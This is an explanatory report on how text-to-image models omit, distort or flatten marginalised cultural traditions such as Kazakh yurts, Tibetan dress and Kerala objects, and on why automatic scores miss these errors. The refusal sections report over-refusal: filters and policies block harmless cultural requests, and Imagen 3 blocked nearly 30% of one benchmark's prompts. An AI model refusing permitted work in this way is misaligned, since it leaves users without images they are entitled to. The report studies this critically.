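# Bias in text-to-image models against marginalised cultural traditions, and whether keyword blocking or curated datasets reduce it

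## How a text-to-image system works, and three ways it can fail a tradition

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its makers train it on a very large number of captioned images, from which it learns which shapes and colours go with which words. People now make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

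When a prompt asks for a wedding or a street without naming a place, a text-to-image model usually produces a Western-looking picture. When the prompt names a less documented culture, particularly a nomadic, pastoral or Indigenous one, the picture often shows a stereotype or a blend of that culture with its neighbours. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers on bias in these models, of which 32 deal with gender but only 6 with geography and culture. Two commonly suggested remedies are blocking certain words and training on images that people have picked for accuracy. Each acts on only some parts of the system, so whether it can help depends on which part causes the problem.

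### From prompt to picture

When someone types "a family at home" into a commercial chatbot, the prompt doesn't specify a country, period or kind of dwelling. The system has to fill in these details to produce a picture, and several of its parts can do so.

A text-to-image system first checks the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes a language model that compares each request with company policy and refuses those that break it before they reach the image model. A second model then examines the text along with any pictures the user has uploaded. Models like these are called prompt classifiers, and they are trained to judge the whole prompt. Keyword blocking is cruder because it refuses any prompt that contains a word on a list. The prompt "A family at home" should pass both kinds of check.

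In many commercial products a language model then rewrites the prompt, a step known as prompt revision. OpenAI's documentation for developers has a small example. The user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf; the revised version puts the scarf on the otter, makes both animals "cute and friendly" and asks for a heartwarming style. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for the now-retired model DALL-E 3, shows a heavier hand. Six words about a watercolour of the Seattle skyline became a paragraph of more than eighty, with a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier that nobody had asked for. (Microsoft's page also puts the content filter after the revision, so the order of these first steps varies.)

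For our family, the rewriter might add a sofa and a reading lamp, or almost nothing. People who use the web version of such a product normally can't see the new text or switch the step off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, and their experiments trace some of the stereotypes in finished pictures to this step. In newer products, search results may also shape the picture. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can run live web searches to fill out a basic prompt.

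Next, a text encoder converts the words into lists of numbers that the image model can use, with similar numbers for phrases of similar meaning. The encoder is often a language model. *Lens* (2026), for example, uses the compact language model Qwen3-0.6B in its small experimental models. If a word was rare in the encoder's training data, the numbers for it probably carry little of its meaning. *Shanyrak*, the Kazakh name for the crown of a felt tent, is a likely example.

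A diffusion model, the most familiar design, then starts from an image of pure random noise. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* explains that the program removes a little noise at a time until a picture remains, a skill it learned by training on countless real images and their noisy versions. The encoded prompt steers each step, and a setting called guidance controls how strongly. For details the prompt doesn't specify, the model falls back on what was common in its training images. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so one picture tells you little about the system.

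Not every product works this way. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is part of the company's general-purpose model, and according to heise online's reconstruction, it draws the final picture line by line from top to bottom. This design also has to fill the gaps in a prompt from what it learned in training, so the difference matters less here than it might seem.

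Last, the safety monitor inspects the finished image. If the image passes, the user gets a family at home. Otherwise the system withholds it.

### How the makers build the model

The makers of the leading commercial systems disclose little about their training data. OpenAI lists its sources as the public internet, partner companies, users and paid trainers, and says it filters the data for quality and risk. Teams that publish their training methods give figures. *Mage-Flow* (2026), for example, started with roughly 10 billion image–text pairs and kept about 1.3 billion.

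Several filters remove images from the training data. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) drops pictures below about a million pixels, then any that score under 60 on an automatic measure of beauty. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) uses a version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, and drops pairs that score below 0.20. Researchers also use CLIP to grade finished pictures, so its blind spots can affect both the training data and the evaluation. A herder's dim phone photograph of a tent interior might fail one of these filters, while a travel brochure photograph passes them all. Some teams then replace the original captions. For *Lens*, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote long English descriptions of about 800 million images.

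Developers know that web data covers some subjects poorly. *Mage-Flow* lists rare objects and under-represented styles among the areas where this data is sparse, and its team added extra material to cover them. Adding such material requires someone to choose which rare subjects and styles to include.

This process produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of images, which changes how the model draws the subjects in that set. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power. It leaves the base model's weights (its parameters) fixed and trains a small add-on. A curated dataset is a set of images and captions that people have selected and checked for a purpose, in this case cultural accuracy.

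### Three faults, and one felt tent

The portable round dwelling of the Central Asian steppe, called a yurt in English and a ger in Mongolian, is a good test case because it's famous and people still get it wrong. A lattice wall carries roof poles that meet in a wooden crown, and felt covers the frame. According to the Kazakh website nmrk.kz, the three main parts are the *kerege* (wall), the *uwyk* (poles) and the *shanyrak* (crown), which is a sacred symbol of the family's wellbeing. A yurt usually has no separate rooms, so families who could afford it put up one to sleep in and another to cook in. The examples below illustrate the faults and are not measurements of any particular system.

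**Omission by default** means that a tradition never appears unless the prompt names it. For example, a thousand prompts for "a house" might produce no yurts. The yurt was the main housing of Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and Karakalpaks (a Turkic people of western Uzbekistan) until the late 19th century, but by the 1930s and 1940s it survived mainly among shepherds on seasonal migration, according to Euronews (2025). A system that drew yurts for half of all houses would badly misrepresent the world's housing. The fault lies in the full set of pictures, which leaves out a real kind of home, and not in any single picture of a brick house.

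The same thing happens with events that every society has. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that prompts for weddings, holidays and funerals gave mostly Western settings, and in some cases only Western ones. When prompts described towns and cities with a flattering adjective, such as "beautiful", two image models produced Western places in 99% of images, compared with roughly 62% of Google image search results. Search engines also select what they show, so 62% isn't a neutral baseline, but the gap suggests that the models show a narrower range of places than the web does.

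Community participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) disagreed about how much this matters. Most found the Western default a problem. Some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs some default, provided it isn't always Western, and participants suggested that a model could offer several pictures from different cultural settings. That seems to me the right target for this fault, since it adds variety across pictures without changing the individual pictures.

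**Distortion when named** happens when the prompt names a tradition but the picture misrepresents it. A user who asks for "a Kazakh yurt" may get a row of identical white tents on a mown meadow, ready for tourists. Such camps exist, but the model distorts the tradition if it draws nothing else. It may also mix in features of a neighbouring tradition. A Mongolian ger usually has posts under the crown and straight roof poles, and its crown often takes the form of a Buddhist wheel, while Kazakh and Kyrgyz yurts have bent poles and normally stand without posts. A wheel-shaped crown on a "Kazakh" yurt is therefore a mistake that a Kazakh viewer may well notice but an outsider won't. UNESCO also lists the traditions separately. The National Center for Cultural Heritage's *Traditional craftsmanship of the Mongol Ger and its associated customs* records that the craft of the Mongolian ger has been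 on the heritage list since 2013. Kazakh and Kyrgyz yurt-making has had its own entry since 2014, and Kabar's *UNESCO adds Central Asian yurt tradition to its heritage list* (2025) reports that entry's extension to the Karakalpak yurt.

There is little evidence so far that models mix neighbouring cultures in this region. *How AI sees national clothing* (2026), from the Kazakh news outlet El.kz, describes AI pictures of national dress that combine elements of different cultures, but this is a journalist's observation with no counts. Elsewhere, models can miss the subject entirely. In *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well these systems draw lesser-known cultural artefacts, one image meant to show *kiping*, a colourful leaf-shaped rice wafer from the Philippines, showed a cartoon cat with a sprayer instead.

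Flattening is a subtler distortion that reduces a culture to a few signs, repeated whatever the subject. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025), 28.4% of images generated from prompts naming a nationality showed people in traditional dress. In the two athletic activities that the study checked for practicality, 15.9% of images showed people in clothes unsuited to the sport. In *GeoDiv* (2026), the generated houses in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had only flat roofs. Many Egyptian houses do have flat roofs, so each image could be accurate even though the set as a whole is wrong to leave out other kinds of roof.

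The simplest failure is **refusal**, where the system doesn't produce the requested image. A request for a picture of a ger can be refused because of the ger's ornament. One traditional Mongolian symbol of strength is the *khas*, a swastika centuries older than the Nazi one. A keyword filter that matches the word "swastika" would block a request for a herder's furniture decorated with one as well as a request for propaganda, and a check on the finished image might block the picture even if the prompt got through. Engineers call the refusal of a harmless request over-refusal.

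Urman and colleagues sent 8,960 prompts about everyday situations to each of three commercial systems and retried refusals up to five times. Google's Imagen 4 produced images for all of them. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced images for 8,808 and its GPT-Image 1.5 for 8,855, so both refused under 2%. But the refusals fell disproportionately on political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, which the overall rates don't show.

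The rate also depends on how many safeguards a company uses. In tests of its GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI found that the system accepted 94.1% of permissible requests when only the prompt and output filters could block them. When the chat model could also refuse, acceptance fell to 85.6%, while the share of results within policy rose from 95.5% to 97.1%. The prompts came from testers trying to break the system, so ordinary users would presumably get fewer refusals. The 2026 system card is less useful here because its results cover only prompts that OpenAI designed to elicit forbidden images.

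### Who counts as marginalised, and what "nomadic" covers

In this report, a marginalised tradition is a living culture with little presence in the data used to train image models and little say in the companies that make them. The term is narrower than "poor" or "oppressed". For example, Kazakhstan's coat of arms has a shanyrak, the roof ring of a yurt, at its centre. The yurt is a national symbol there, but it can still be rare in a training set.

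"Marginalised" does not mean "non-Western" either. The Sámi, whose homeland spans northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and part of Russia, live mostly in rich Western countries, as do many Roma. Japan is non-Western but has a large presence online. Population is no better a guide. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) found that captions in large training sets refer to Norway more often than to Mexico, which has more than twenty times as many people.

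Flattening doesn't follow the line between West and non-West either. When Urman and colleagues measured how much automatic prompt rewriting reduces a place to a few stock words, Swiss and Nordic settings were the most affected, with words like "alpine" and "chalet" appearing in prompts on almost any topic. Romania was among the least affected. I wouldn't conclude that the Swiss are marginalised, because many other pictures of them are in circulation and they have much more power to object than marginalised groups do. But the result shows that presence in the data doesn't by itself protect a culture from caricature.

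Standard audits are least likely to measure the traditions most at risk. Basu and colleagues count by country, and Urman and colleagues pair languages with countries or regions. A people without a state of its own, such as the Sámi or the Tuareg, has no row in a table of countries. Urman and colleagues also list Central Asia among the regions that their test leaves out or covers with a single setting.

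"Nomadic" needs even more care, because it groups peoples who have little to do with one another. Kazakhs speak a Turkic language and Mongolians a Mongolic one. The Tuareg of the Sahara speak a Berber language. The Bedouin, Arabic-speaking herders of the Middle East and North Africa, are known for black goat-hair tents that look nothing like a yurt. Some Sámi herd reindeer, though most do other work. The Roma, whose ancestors came from northern India, were never a herding people; those who travelled mostly did so for trade and crafts, or because others drove them out. Many people in all of these groups now live in houses and flats. A prompt for "a nomadic family" therefore has no single correct picture, and a model that always produces a horseman, a tent and an empty plain is wrong even if it gets the embroidery right.

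That picture is misleading even for the people it fits best. *Diabolus ex Machina* (2026), a study of forced migration in Kazakhstan, notes that Kazakh herders relied on horses far more than most other nomads did, and that their form of society was particular to them. Their movements could look erratic to outsiders, but the Kazakh verb for nomadic life implies travel to known places along customary routes, closer to a yearly round between fixed pastures than to wandering.

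## What audits of non-Western culture have measured

Researchers audit how image models draw non-Western cultures in three main ways. Some hold workshops where people from a culture look at pictures of it and explain what is wrong. Workshops reveal errors that an outsider wouldn't think to look for, but the groups are too small to show how common an error is. Others ask people who know the culture to score each picture against a real object or a list of features. These scores allow comparisons between models, but only on what the researchers put on the list. The cheapest method is to have a program do the scoring. It can cover many thousands of pictures, but it works only if the program detects the errors that people from the culture notice.

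### When the prompt names no place

*Back to the Communities* reports on online workshops held in March and April 2025 with 34 people, most of whom described themselves as experts in a relevant field. In groups, they gave Google's Gemini a plain request and then added cultural detail step by step. "Standard breakfast" almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs, and a breakfast from north-east India took several more attempts. One group asked for children engaging with technology and got something like a museum visit, then asked for African children, and then for a Congolese village. A participant from South Africa thought the village picture was true to daily life in rural Africa, while one from the UK found the children regimented and compared the picture to aid organisations' imagery.

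In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues measured the defaults of five openly available image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, by running a fixed set of prompts through each. The prompts covered six countries (China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States) and 36 subjects in eight categories, from staple foods to brides and grooms. Each subject had a traditional version, a modern version and one that specified no era. The team also ran prompts that named no country.

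The team used CLIP to turn every picture into a list of numbers, then grouped similar pictures into clusters. A country's profile is the share of its pictures in each cluster. The proximity of two countries is the harmonic mean of the cosine similarity of their profiles and one minus their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Identical profiles score 1. Pictures from prompts that named no country scored 0.892 against the American ones, the highest of any pair. China and Korea scored 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria 0.864.

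The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the order of those three pairs means little. But pictures with no country specified were about as close to the American ones as the Korean pictures were to the Chinese ones. It is harder to say whether the default is specifically American, because the United States is the only Western country in the sample. A default that looked German or Australian would probably also have been closest to the American pictures.

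The models' default images reflect a particular period as well as a place. When the prompt named no country, all five models tended to produce modern images, as they did for the United States. Houses, religious rituals and landmarks usually looked traditional for the other countries, but often looked modern for the United States.

Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, argue that image models now set the United States and Britain apart from all other countries, rather than the West from the rest. They generated 396 pictures, one for each combination of 12 countries, 11 subjects (such as women, festivals and cuisine) and three models (GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana). They used four vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, to count political symbols such as flags and cultural ones such as ethnic dress. Two experts checked 67 of the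 pictures. The seven non-Western countries averaged 4.0 cultural symbols per picture, against 2.9 for the five Western ones. Flags appeared mostly in pictures of the United States and Britain, which averaged about 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, while France and Germany averaged 0.3 and 0.2.

The claim that France and Germany now count among the exotic countries is weaker than it looks. Zhao and Liu's overall index subtracts an "exoticization" score from a "sovereignty" score, and a missing flag counts against a country in both. A picture of an entirely modern street with no flags, government buildings or cultural symbols scores 0 for sovereignty and 0.3 for exoticization, or −0.3 overall. Australia, which the study places on the exotic side, averaged −0.24, which is above the score for that street. Germany (−0.49) and France (−0.44) fall below it, but only by 0.19 and 0.14, much less than their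 distance from zero.

The festival result, one of the study's largest, also has a problem. Non-Western festivals averaged 6.8 cultural symbols per picture and Western ones 4.4, but the significance test implies 144 observations, while 12 countries and three models give only 36 festival pictures. The analysis may have counted each vision-language model's coding separately, which would make the result less certain than the paper suggests. With only one picture per combination, the study is better evidence that a gap exists than of which countries fall on each side of it.

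### When the prompt names the culture

The last part of *Back to the Communities* tested prompts that name a place. Gemini generated pictures of 13 everyday subjects for eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Each prompt was run three times, for a total of 312 pictures. For each country, a member of the research team from that country and two or three other people from there rated the pictures. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered half of those demeaning.

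The raters' comments give more detail about the errors than the percentage does. Pictures of Irish birthday parties included leprechaun hats and shamrocks. Mexican raters recognised decorations from the Pixar film *Coco*, which belong to the Day of the Dead and not to everyday life. South Korean raters found Chinese and Japanese elements in pictures of Korea, and the group from Kazakhstan reported similar blending. One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen. Only the Swiss German rater objected, while the two French-speaking Swiss raters found the picture coherent or mostly coherent, so a panel without the Swiss German rater would have passed it.

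The 75% also reflects the views of three or four people per country, and a different panel might well have given another figure. The Ugandan group called 60% of its pictures demeaning, partly because thatched huts appeared even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. The Swiss group found every picture of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, because they recognised the idealised image that the country promotes to tourists. The Nigerian group called only 3% demeaning, but the one woman in the group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, objected to a picture that both men accepted. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.53 for the Pakistani group and −0.06 for the Nigerian one.

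Audits can cover many more images if the question is narrow. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* covered 2,060 images, and traditional dress appeared in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. The share varied with the activity, from 45% for couples cooking at home to 12% for a person working on a laptop. Some of the traditional dress may come from prompt revision, as in the experiments of Urman and colleagues.

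The study has no baseline for these rates. Many people in the Gulf states do wear a robe to a coffee shop, and the study labelled any outfit that looked traditional, including a neighbouring country's, without measuring how often people there wear it. The sports pictures are better evidence of a fault, because clothes unsuited to running are wrong for joggers anywhere. The results also leave out South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar. OpenAI's interface raised a safety flag whenever a prompt contained "South Sudan", and "Sudan" and "Myanmar" caused problems later, although the prompts only asked for people cooking, jogging, playing football, working from home or drinking coffee.

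In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested whether models draw what a person from the country depicted would expect to see. They wrote 983 short prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries, including India, Iran, Brazil, Poland and Canada. They generated pictures from these prompts with GPT-Image, Google's Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. Three raters scored each picture, giving 10,911 ratings in total. Nearly all the raters had grown up in the country they rated and still lived there.

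In 44% of the ratings, the image got less than full marks for matching the prompt. About 68% of these failures involved details stated in the prompt, and about 49% involved details left unstated, such as the sacred fire or the priest at a Hindu wedding. Some failures involved both. Raters in Germany, Poland, Canada and Brazil complained mostly about stated details, while raters in Japan and Iran complained mostly about missing rituals, clothing or local settings. One explanation is that the models have learned more of the unstated details of Western life, though raters in different countries may also have had different ideas of what to complain about.

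Raters complained of stereotyping in only 10% to 16% of the pictures in *CulturalFrames*, depending on the model, compared with 75% in the Gemini study. The studies used different prompts and models, and they also differed in what each rater saw. Nayak and colleagues generated one picture per prompt from each model, and they acknowledge that a rater can't easily spot a stereotype from a single example. One picture of a thatched hut is unremarkable, but the Ugandan raters saw thatched huts repeatedly and then discussed them.

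*CulturalFrames* also counts refusals. Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the 983 prompts (29.5%), mainly because of a policy against depicting children, while GPT-Image blocked five. Google probably did not write the policy with culture in mind, but it excludes much of family and festival life, such as grandchildren greeting their grandfather.

For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with 27 people, who were either blind and low-vision people in the UK or current and former residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Each group discussed two objects that matter to it, using real photographs and generated pictures. The researchers turned the points participants agreed on into a rubric of yes/no questions for each object and left out disputed points. A *Kasavu* saree from Kerala, for example,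 must be white with a gold border, and one participant said that without these "it's just a saree."

Five models, from DALL-E 3 to GPT Image-1, then generated 50 pictures of each object, and a researcher who had led the workshops graded them. A picture passed only if it met every point on its rubric. The white guide cane had the highest pass rate, at 40%. The saree passed in 12% of pictures, the *mridangam*, a South Indian drum, in 10%, and the *Chundan Vallam*, Kerala's racing snake boat, in none. A more lenient rule would give higher rates. But the prompts were as direct as "a photo of a guide cane", and participants chose features that determine whether the object works or whether anyone would recognise it. The cane and an electronic braille notetaker (8%) also scored low, which shows that distortion isn't confined to non-Western cultures.

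### What newer models have changed

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri and colleagues asked people from South Asia to judge, as experts, pictures of their own cultures, and concluded that the models reproduced an outsider's view. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues released the UCOGC benchmark, which Nayak and colleagues list as having 752 prompts from 30 countries and 67,620 human annotations. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 misrepresented over half of the cultural objects in the benchmark.

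That figure and the snake boat's 0% come from different objects and different pass marks, so the gap between them doesn't show that things have got worse. Comparisons within one study are safer. In *CulturalFrames*, GPT-Image averaged 0.85 out of 1 for matching the prompt and Imagen 3 averaged 0.79, while the two open models averaged 0.66 and 0.63. Johnson and colleagues found that the kind of error also differs between models. Every mridangam from DALL-E 3, FLUX.1 and the Stable Diffusion models lacked the black disc on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. GPT Image-1 failed mainly by adding decorative patterns to the drum's body.

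Stereotyping has decreased less. Raters in six of the ten *CulturalFrames* countries found the closed models more stereotypical than the open ones, even though the closed models followed the prompts better. In the nationalities study, traditional dress appeared in 31% of DALL-E 3's pictures and 26% of the newer Gemini 3 Pro's, while the share with clothes unsuited to the sport rose from 14% to 18%. None of these studies tested the image models OpenAI released in 2026, which may well make fewer plain errors.

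### Can users just name the culture?

One could reasonably object that a picture of breakfast has to show some particular breakfast, so every model must have a default. On this view, a default of bacon and eggs is a minor inconvenience, because anyone who wants a Somali breakfast can type "Somali".

Workshop participants in *Back to the Communities* suggested that models do more than offer several pictures. A model could ask where the user is, or use their location to choose a more suitable picture. If it doesn't recognise *canjeero*, a Somali flatbread, it should tell the user instead of substituting chapati or Ethiopian injera. One participant wanted models to refuse to depict small communities that have chosen to keep their information out of AI training. Refusing would respect a community's wishes only if someone had asked what they were.

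The evidence suggests that naming the culture in a prompt is not enough to get an accurate picture. The pictures of drums and boats came from prompts that named the object, and the prompts in the eight-country Gemini test all named a place. A participant from Myanmar wanted pictures related to the culture of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority from that country. The participant gave precise descriptions to "almost every AI platform" and still got the wrong faces and things.

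More detailed prompts seem to help. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had a language model add the missing objects, people and setting. When FLUX.1 generated images from the longer prompts, the average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4 on VIEScore, which uses a vision-language model rather than people to grade images. Some of that gain may be luck, because prompts chosen for their low scores tend to do better on a second try anyway. The method also needs a person or program that can identify what is missing. A user unfamiliar with Hindu weddings, for example, won't notice that the fire has been left out.

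Users can also try to correct an image after it is generated, and Seo and colleagues tested this in several ways. In the main experiment, they told an editing model five times in a row to change an image so that it represented a given subject in a given country. Experts from that country rated the original and edited versions from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation. The average of the two scores fell sharply for most combinations of model and country. Because the average includes image quality, part of the fall may come from blur, distorted hands and other damage caused by repeated editing, and cultural representation may have declined less than the average suggests.

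In one of the other two tests, editing models started from a plain green mannequin and added a background, some text in the local script, food, clothing and accessories. The text often came out as gibberish, and image quality was lowest at the accessories step. In the other test, models restyled a whole scene for another country. One model tended to change the colours or add a national symbol, and left the clothes, objects and buildings mostly as they were. Scenes restyled for the United States stayed photographic, but those for other countries often turned into drawings or paintings.

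So the objection holds for users who want a well-documented subject from a leading model and know enough to check the result. Other users have to do extra work, and some still don't get the image they want.

### Why the usual scores miss these errors

While the experts' scores fell over those five rounds of editing, CLIPScore, the standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed flat or rose slightly. CLIPScore uses a model called CLIP to convert the picture and the text into two lists of numbers, then measures how nearly the lists point in the same direction. CLIP learned which pictures go with which words from captioned images on the web. Its score for a "Swiss" prompt therefore depends on which pictures people have captioned that way, and a picture of a man in Bavarian lederhosen might well score highly.

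Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, doesn't use the prompt at all. A vision network turns a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones into numbers, and FID compares the averages (μ) and the covariances (Σ) of the two sets:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A low FID means that the generated set as a whole resembles the real one. One mridangam with the wrong drum skin barely changes the score, and if the real photographs contain no mridangams, there is nothing to compare it with. FID can therefore improve even if every generated mridangam is still inaccurate.

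Both measures also reflect patterns in the data behind them. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* scored its pictures with CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and the language model GPT-4.1 mini. When the prompt named the country, all three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress. The averages with and without it were 33.5 and 32.8 for CLIP, 26.6 and 24.7 for ALIGN, and 80.0 and 74.4 for GPT-4.1 mini. Footballers and joggers in unsuitable clothes also scored higher than those dressed for sport. When the researcher removed the country's name from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored traditional dress lower, and CLIP's results were inconsistent.

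This makes sense because the score measures how well a picture matches its text. When the text says "a couple from Oman" and the picture shows an ordinary kitchen, a robe may be the only visible sign of Oman, so a picture with a robe scores higher. The differences in score are small, but a developer who generates several pictures and keeps the best-scoring ones would end up with more robes each time.

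Nayak and colleagues compared six automatic measures with their human ratings. CLIPScore did consistently badly. The best measure of how well images matched the prompt, UnifiedReward, which is trained on human preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.31 with people's scores. People's scores correlated with one another at only 0.38, so no program could have done much better by imitating them. A stronger reason to doubt the automatic measures is that their explanations differed from people's. VIEScore's explanations averaged 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the human raters' complaints.

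### What culture-aware scoring does instead

The newer methods break the judgement into questions about what the picture shows. Seo and colleagues retrieve Wikipedia passages about the subject, have a small language model write yes/no questions from them, and have a model that can examine the picture answer the questions. Experts had picked the best and worst of four versions of each image, the original and three edited ones. The program chose the same best picture 73.8% of the time and the same worst one 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the experts tended to prefer the unedited picture and dislike the most edited one, so a program that only detected heavy editing might also have done quite well. The method also depends on Wikipedia, which probably has the least information on poorly documented traditions.

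Johnson and colleagues used the communities' own rubrics in place of Wikipedia, then tested whether GPT-4o could apply them. It agreed with the human annotator on 78% to 88% of pictures, but so few pictures passed that a judge could reach high agreement by failing every picture without looking. The last column of the table shows the agreement that such a judge would reach, calculated from their figures.

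| Object | Passed by the human annotator | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement between them | Agreement if every picture fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| *Pallanguzhi* (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| *Mridangam* (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| *Kasavu* saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| *Chundan Vallam* (snake boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

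GPT-4o does better than the blind judge, which fails every picture, only on the cane. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the blind judge can never identify a good picture, while GPT-4o recognised 87% of the acceptable sarees. It recognised only 22% of the acceptable pallanguzhi pictures. It was also too lenient on five of the six objects, and approved 17% of the snake boat pictures when none was right.

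GPT-4o judged colour much more reliably than shape or arrangement, though shape is often what separates one tradition's object from its neighbour's. It agreed with the human on 98% of pictures about whether a cane was white, but on 43% about the shape of the snake boat's stern and 39% about whether the dots formed a valid braille cell. GPT-4o's own rubrics were also flawed. The one for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is of no use to a blind person. The community's rubric is therefore the hardest part of the method to replace, and writing one takes workshops for every object.

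A cheaper option is to improve the general-purpose scoring model. When Nayak and colleagues gave VIEScore the same instructions as their human raters, its correlation with them rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. Training helped more. UnifiedReward reached 0.31, against 0.17 for the model it started from, although its training wasn't specific to culture. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a scoring model built for cultural detail, which developers can use to steer an image model's training. It treats a picture as culturally aligned if it is plausible for the prompt, so more than one Swiss costume can qualify. But the benchmark still uses countries to stand for cultures.

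*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tries to measure the values that a picture implies, such as power distance, the degree to which people accept differences in rank. The method has two versions. In the first, three models read only a description of the scene and list details that would point to high or low power distance. In the second, three models examine the finished picture and list the evidence they find, which can include unexpected details that the image generator added. Several models then check each item independently, and the majority decides. The vote can correct one model's mistake but not an error that all the models share. If none of them knows what a snake boat's stern should look like, they may agree on the wrong answer.

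## The evidence on nomadic, pastoral and Indigenous traditions

Few researchers have tested how image models draw nomadic, pastoral or Indigenous peoples. Urman and colleagues' benchmark of 31 language-place pairs includes little or nothing from Central Asia, because a native speaker had to check the translated prompts and the budget was limited. Other teams probably face the same limits. A people with few pictures online and few available raters can therefore be missing from both the training data and the tests.

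Some audits include these peoples' countries without reporting on them separately. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* generated ten pictures for each of 206 countries, including Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Mongolia. But it reports averages by World Bank region, which groups Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with Germany and Spain, and Mongolia with the rest of East Asia and the Pacific, so the results for the three countries can't be separated out. Its label for traditional dress is also too broad to show whether one country's dress was confused with another's.

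The remaining evidence consists of a few small studies, some documented incidents in Australia and a Kazakh press report. A study with fixed prompts and raters can give a rough idea of how often a fault occurs. An incident proves only that someone made a faulty picture and that other people saw it. A journalist's general impression is even weaker evidence, though it can suggest what to test.

### What the small studies found

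The closest thing to a test by Kazakh raters is the eight-country Gemini study in *Back to the Communities*, which included 39 pictures meant to show Kazakhstan. One rater attributed the blending in these pictures to features from elsewhere in Central Asia. This is direct evidence that the model mixes neighbouring cultures, but it comes from a few people and one model. The prompts named the country and subjects such as a birthday party, and didn't ask for herders or yurts, so the study is better evidence about pictures of modern Kazakhstan than of its pastoral tradition.

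The most detailed study concerns Tibetans, many of whom have traditionally lived by herding. *Can AI See the Unseen?* (2025), from a team based mainly in Wuhan, compares AI-generated illustrations for a Tibetan children's story with hand-drawn ones. To choose a system, the researchers asked six language models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and ERNIE from the Chinese company Baidu, to write such a story 20 times each. They scored the results in two ways. ROUGE-N measures how much of an expert-approved reference text reappears in the model's story:

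ROUGE-N = (sequences of N words in the reference that also appear in the story) / (all sequences of N words in the reference)

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same request repeatedly. If p(i) is the probability that an answer has meaning i, then:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

H is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the meanings diverge. ERNIE had the best balance of the two scores and spread its vocabulary most evenly over seven areas of Tibetan culture, such as dress, food and etiquette. DeepSeek's model was the most consistent, but much of its Tibetan vocabulary was personal names. Three experts on Tibetan culture examined terms that were hard to classify and agreed that one, "Digital Guardian Spirit", was an invention.

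This procedure picked the system that wrote best about Tibet. The researchers then used ERNIE's image generator without comparing how well the six systems generated images.

In the story, a girl called Drolma helps her mother dye cloth for a *bangdian*, the striped apron traditionally worn by Tibetan women. ERNIE generated 20 candidate pictures for each of seven scenes and three character portraits. The researchers kept only pictures that three of them had independently accepted, and rejected about two-thirds. The human illustrations followed the same story and prompts. The paper describes the artist as a commissioned professional in one place and the artists as graduate students in another. An eye tracker then recorded where 38 people looked as they compared the pictures. The participants were students and teachers of art, design and computer science who used AI tools for more than ten hours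 a week. The researchers selected them for that experience, not for any knowledge of Tibet.

The AI pictures contained several kinds of error:

- Robes closed in the wrong direction, and accessories appeared in muddled combinations.
- Buildings mixed in other ethnic groups' styles, where the hand-drawn ones had the sloping outline and black window frames of Tibetan houses.
- Prayer wheels and butter teapots had distorted shapes.
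- The dyeing scene showed chemical dyes, although the traditional craft uses plants.
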